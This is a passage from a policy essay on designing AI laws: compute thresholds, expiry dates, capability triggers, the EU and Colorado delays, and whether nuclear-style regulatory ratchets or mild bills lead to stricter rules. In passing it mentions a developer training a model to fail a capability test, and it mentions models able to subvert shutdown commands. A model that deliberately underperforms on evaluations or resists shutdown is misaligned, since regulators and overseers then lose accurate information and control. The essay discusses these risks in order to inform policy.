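| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Head of the new department | Unclear | Unclear |

The FRONTIER Act does not give the Under Secretary enough power to follow its instructions. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, the Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the Under Secretary could report the problem to Congress but could not lower a threshold to cover those models.

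The required reviews may also be too slow. The FRONTIER Act requires one at least every two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold that was right on the first day would be wrong by a factor of nine after two years. A new threshold couldn't take effect for another 180 days, when the error would be a factor of about 15.

According to The Standard, the head of the new department would adjust the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's threshold every year, though the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office doesn't mention this power. If "adjust" includes lowering the threshold, the department, unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, could keep up with better training methods.

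Officials could misuse either power. An Under Secretary who disliked the FRONTIER Act could raise its threshold above the largest model in existence, and the law would cover nobody. This would contradict the instruction to cover dangerous models, but someone would have to sue to overturn the change. The companies freed from the law would have no reason to sue, and an ordinary citizen would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

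An official with the power to lower the threshold could use it to harass a particular company or bring university laboratories under a law meant for industry. Those developers could sue at once, so courts would catch this kind of abuse more often. The abuse would be more serious under the Sanders and Casar bill, because a lower threshold would expose more people to prison.

Under US drug law, the Attorney General can ban a new drug at once, but the ban expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless the government completes the ordinary procedure for a permanent one. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1991, even though it lets an official decide what counts as a crime. Congress could similarly let officials lower a compute threshold quickly and have the change expire unless they justified it in full.

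The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives Congress more control. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to federal bills, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but Congress would have to approve it. This protects developers from a reckless Secretary, but it also lets a Senate minority large enough to block a vote keep an obsolete definition in force.

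### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date, such as the seven-year limit on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's testing programme, means Congress must vote again to keep a law. Expiry dates suit rules based on a guess about the future, and legislators may accept a severe rule more readily if they know it will end.

An expiry date also helps people who want the rule gone. Repealing a permanent law takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's agreement, but opponents of a temporary law only have to block its renewal. Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. If a law expires every five years and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the law has about a 51 percent chance (0.8^3) of lasting 20 years. A developer could also postpone a forbidden project until the rule expires.

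Congress may also renew a law without much thought. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help the new nuclear industry for ten years. It has extended the Act repeatedly even though the industry is no longer new, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

A scheduled review leaves the rule in force while somebody examines it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions. The legislature can ignore the advice, so a review like this can do little damage but may also achieve little. The people who choose the reviewers can still influence the result, for example by appointing former employees of the companies under review. The FRONTIER Act's reviewers would have to publish their decision and reasons, so critics could at least dispute them.

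### Triggers based on capability

A rule with a capability trigger applies to any model that reaches a stated ability, so its coverage can change without a new decision. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an early version from a California bill on frontier models. The 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and smaller ones that developers could expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. If a developer later reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute, the bill would still apply.

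The comparison stayed fixed at 2024, so a model dangerous enough to be covered that year would remain covered. The EU AI Act instead compares a model with the most advanced models at the time, so an older model can leave the systemic-risk class without becoming safer.

Applying the California draft required a measure of what a 2024 model of that size could do, but few if any public models were that large yet. Legislators later replaced the performance test with one based on training cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

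Whoever designs or runs the test that triggers a rule can manipulate the outcome. A developer could train its model to fail the test, and an official could choose a test that is sure to bring a disfavoured company's model under the rule. A law could reduce both risks by using several tests from independent bodies and covering any model that reaches the threshold on at least two.

The Sanders and Casar bill would also regulate models by their capabilities after they are built. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The monitoring would catch an ability that appears only when users combine the model with new tools. However, developers can't reliably remove one ability and leave the rest intact, so an order to remove it might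 force them to withdraw the model.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

Legislators have already revised two major AI laws before their main duties started. Under the EU AI Act, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that would turn general duties, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into tests they could run, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadlines.

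In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, or on a final deadline if it never did. Parliament and the member states preferred certainty and instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

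Supporters of the delay said companies couldn't sensibly comply with duties whose details didn't exist. In 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. More than 120 civil-society groups opposed the Omnibus package, which also loosened privacy rules, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The groups had a strong point about the people affected, since better standards in 2028 don't help a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027. But the supporters were right that, without a delay, many firms would have had to guess what the law required.

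The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, following a scandal over such images from xAI's chatbot Grok. Public anger over the images led to the ban within months, while the broad duties were delayed by more than a year.

Postponing a deadline also discourages firms from preparing early for the next one. Suppose a company can spend $4 million now to comply on time, or wait and spend $6 million in a rush if the deadline holds and nothing for now if it is postponed. If the company thinks the chance of postponement is q, waiting costs it (1 − q) × $6 million on average, which is cheaper than preparing now whenever q is more than a third. After one postponement, many companies will think another is at least that likely, so the new deadline will be less effective than the first.

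### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 but urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other businesses said complying would be expensive and would drive start-ups away. Consumer and labour groups defended the law, because people who are rejected for a job or a loan by software seldom learn why. At a special session in August 2025, legislators couldn't agree on how developers and their customers should share liability for discrimination, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

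In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced the Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when software plays a material part in an important decision about them, explain a refusal and offer a human review. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. A rejected applicant will therefore know more about what happened, but the company will have less legal reason to look for bias beforehand.

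Both legislatures acted on predictions, because the original duties had not taken effect and nobody could measure how they worked. The companies' cost estimates may have been right, but neither the EU nor Colorado found out. A drafter can have a few duties that don't depend on unfinished standards start early, such as telling people that software was involved, so that legislators have some evidence when companies ask for changes to the rest.

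### Whether rules tighten by themselves

Some people expect a regulatory ratchet, in which regulators keep adding requirements once a law exists. The opposite happened in Europe and Colorado. Their usual example is nuclear power in the United States, where no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023.

Regulators have more reasons to add rules than to remove them. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the cables of the reactors' safety systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to separate and protect such cables. If an official removes a requirement and an accident follows, the public will blame that official.

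Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, argued in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that regulators were also responding to the growing number of reactors. If each of 10 reactors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the country can expect one accident a century. With 100 reactors, it can expect one a decade unless each is made ten times safer. As companies run more AI agents, AI regulators could face the same pressure.

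Economists and engineers disagree about how much of the rise in cost was due to regulation. Komanoff found that reactors completed in 1978 cost 142 percent more per kilowatt than those completed in 1971, after inflation. The cost of coal plants, which faced many of the same wages and prices, rose 68 percent. So the cost of reactors relative to coal plants rose by

2.42 / 1.68 − 1 = 0.44

or 44 percent. This may understate the effect of regulation, because coal plants also had to install new pollution controls. It may overstate it too, because utilities were building larger and less familiar reactors.

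In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, blamed regulation for most of the increase in the cost of building nuclear plants. By his figures, new requirements in the 1970s meant that a plant of the same output needed 41 percent more steel and 50 percent more piping. Rules that changed during construction were especially expensive, because builders had to tear out finished work.

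In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules. But regulation may have required some of the extra supervision, so their breakdown doesn't fully separate the effect of regulation from other causes.

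Comparing countries doesn't settle the dispute either. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea, which suggests that the American increase was avoidable. Jonathan Koomey and other critics questioned the Korean data and replied that the comparison left out interest during construction, which is a large expense for slow projects. Even if the comparison is sound, South Korea also differed from the United States in building standard designs with the same teams.

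Slower growth in demand for electricity also mattered. American consumption had grown about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew less than half as fast afterwards. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, some of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Regulation probably made nuclear power much more expensive, but utilities would have cancelled many of these reactors under looser rules too.

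### Whether a ratchet could slow AI

Some people who want to slow AI think a similar ratchet would help. They point out that nuclear regulation did not require the world government or police state that critics fear severe AI controls would bring. The rules applied only in the United States, yet reactor research slowed elsewhere too. Most reactors under construction today descend from designs that are more than 50 years old. Innovation in most industries depends on a few places with the right skills and capital, and if regulation weakens one of them, the work doesn't necessarily move. AI may be easier to slow because only a few companies can make the best chips or train the largest models.

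The nuclear case is good evidence against the view that only a tyranny could hold back a valuable technology. However, utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas, while a company that wants an AI agent may have no good substitute. A country could also fall behind on reactors without fearing that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage from them. The nuclear evidence covers about 50 years, so even if a ratchet succeeded, we would learn little from it about a permanent halt.

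A ratchet is also hard to target. American rules made new reactors expensive, while older reactors that lacked some of the improvements kept running. AI rules could likewise delay new models with better safeguards while older ones stay in use. The nuclear ratchet took about a decade to have its full effect, which may be too long for AI.

Officials can also reverse a regulatory ratchet, in which rules only get stricter. Since the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant brings a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. AI regulation may never develop such a ratchet. Europe and Colorado loosened the main duties in their AI laws before enforcing them, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could change only to cover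 fewer companies.

### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Legislators might pass stricter AI laws after milder ones. Supporters of mild rules hope that, besides the rule's direct effects, voting for one makes a politician more willing to vote for a stricter one later. Others expect politicians to become less willing and to say they have already dealt with AI.

Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. About 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign on the same subject. This is known as the foot-in-the-door effect.

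Later experiments produced weaker results. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Arthur Beaman and colleagues, 1983), a meta-analysis that pooled them, found that the effect was real on average but small and variable. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or one in the opposite direction.

Even a large effect would be weak evidence about legislatures. In the experiments, the same person answered both requests, usually within a few weeks, and nobody was lobbying against the second one. A legislature may vote on a stronger AI law years after the weak one, with different members and after new accidents. Companies that accepted the weak law may also spend heavily to stop the strong one. The psychological evidence is also mixed. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) found that students were three times as likely to agree to a small request after refusing a very large one. If legislators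 respond the same way, proposing a ban on superintelligence might mainly make them more likely to pass the FRONTIER Act after rejecting the ban.

The history of regulation has examples of both outcomes. The US drug law of 1906 mostly required honest labels. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and officials could seize it only because the maker had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress required evidence of safety the following year. The disaster created the demand for a stronger law, but the 1906 law had already created an agency that could respond and explain what powers it lacked.

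In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred the states from requiring any other. It banned cigarette advertising on television and radio five years later, but didn't let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco products until 2009. This one case doesn't prove that the warning caused the delay, since the tobacco industry would have fought stronger rules anyway. But by limiting the states, Congress removed one way for stronger rules to develop.

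The state AI laws look more like the drug example so far. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and less than a year later Illinois went further by adding outside audits. This suggests that one state can start from another's text, though it doesn't show that California's politicians became more willing to regulate. Building on another state's law would be harder if Congress adopted the preemption clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

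For organisations campaigning for a ban, how much to work on a disclosure bill often depends on time. They lose little by publicly supporting the bill if no stronger one is competing with it, but a year spent drafting and lobbying for it is a year not spent on the ban. That loss matters more to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, because they may not have time to pass a second law.
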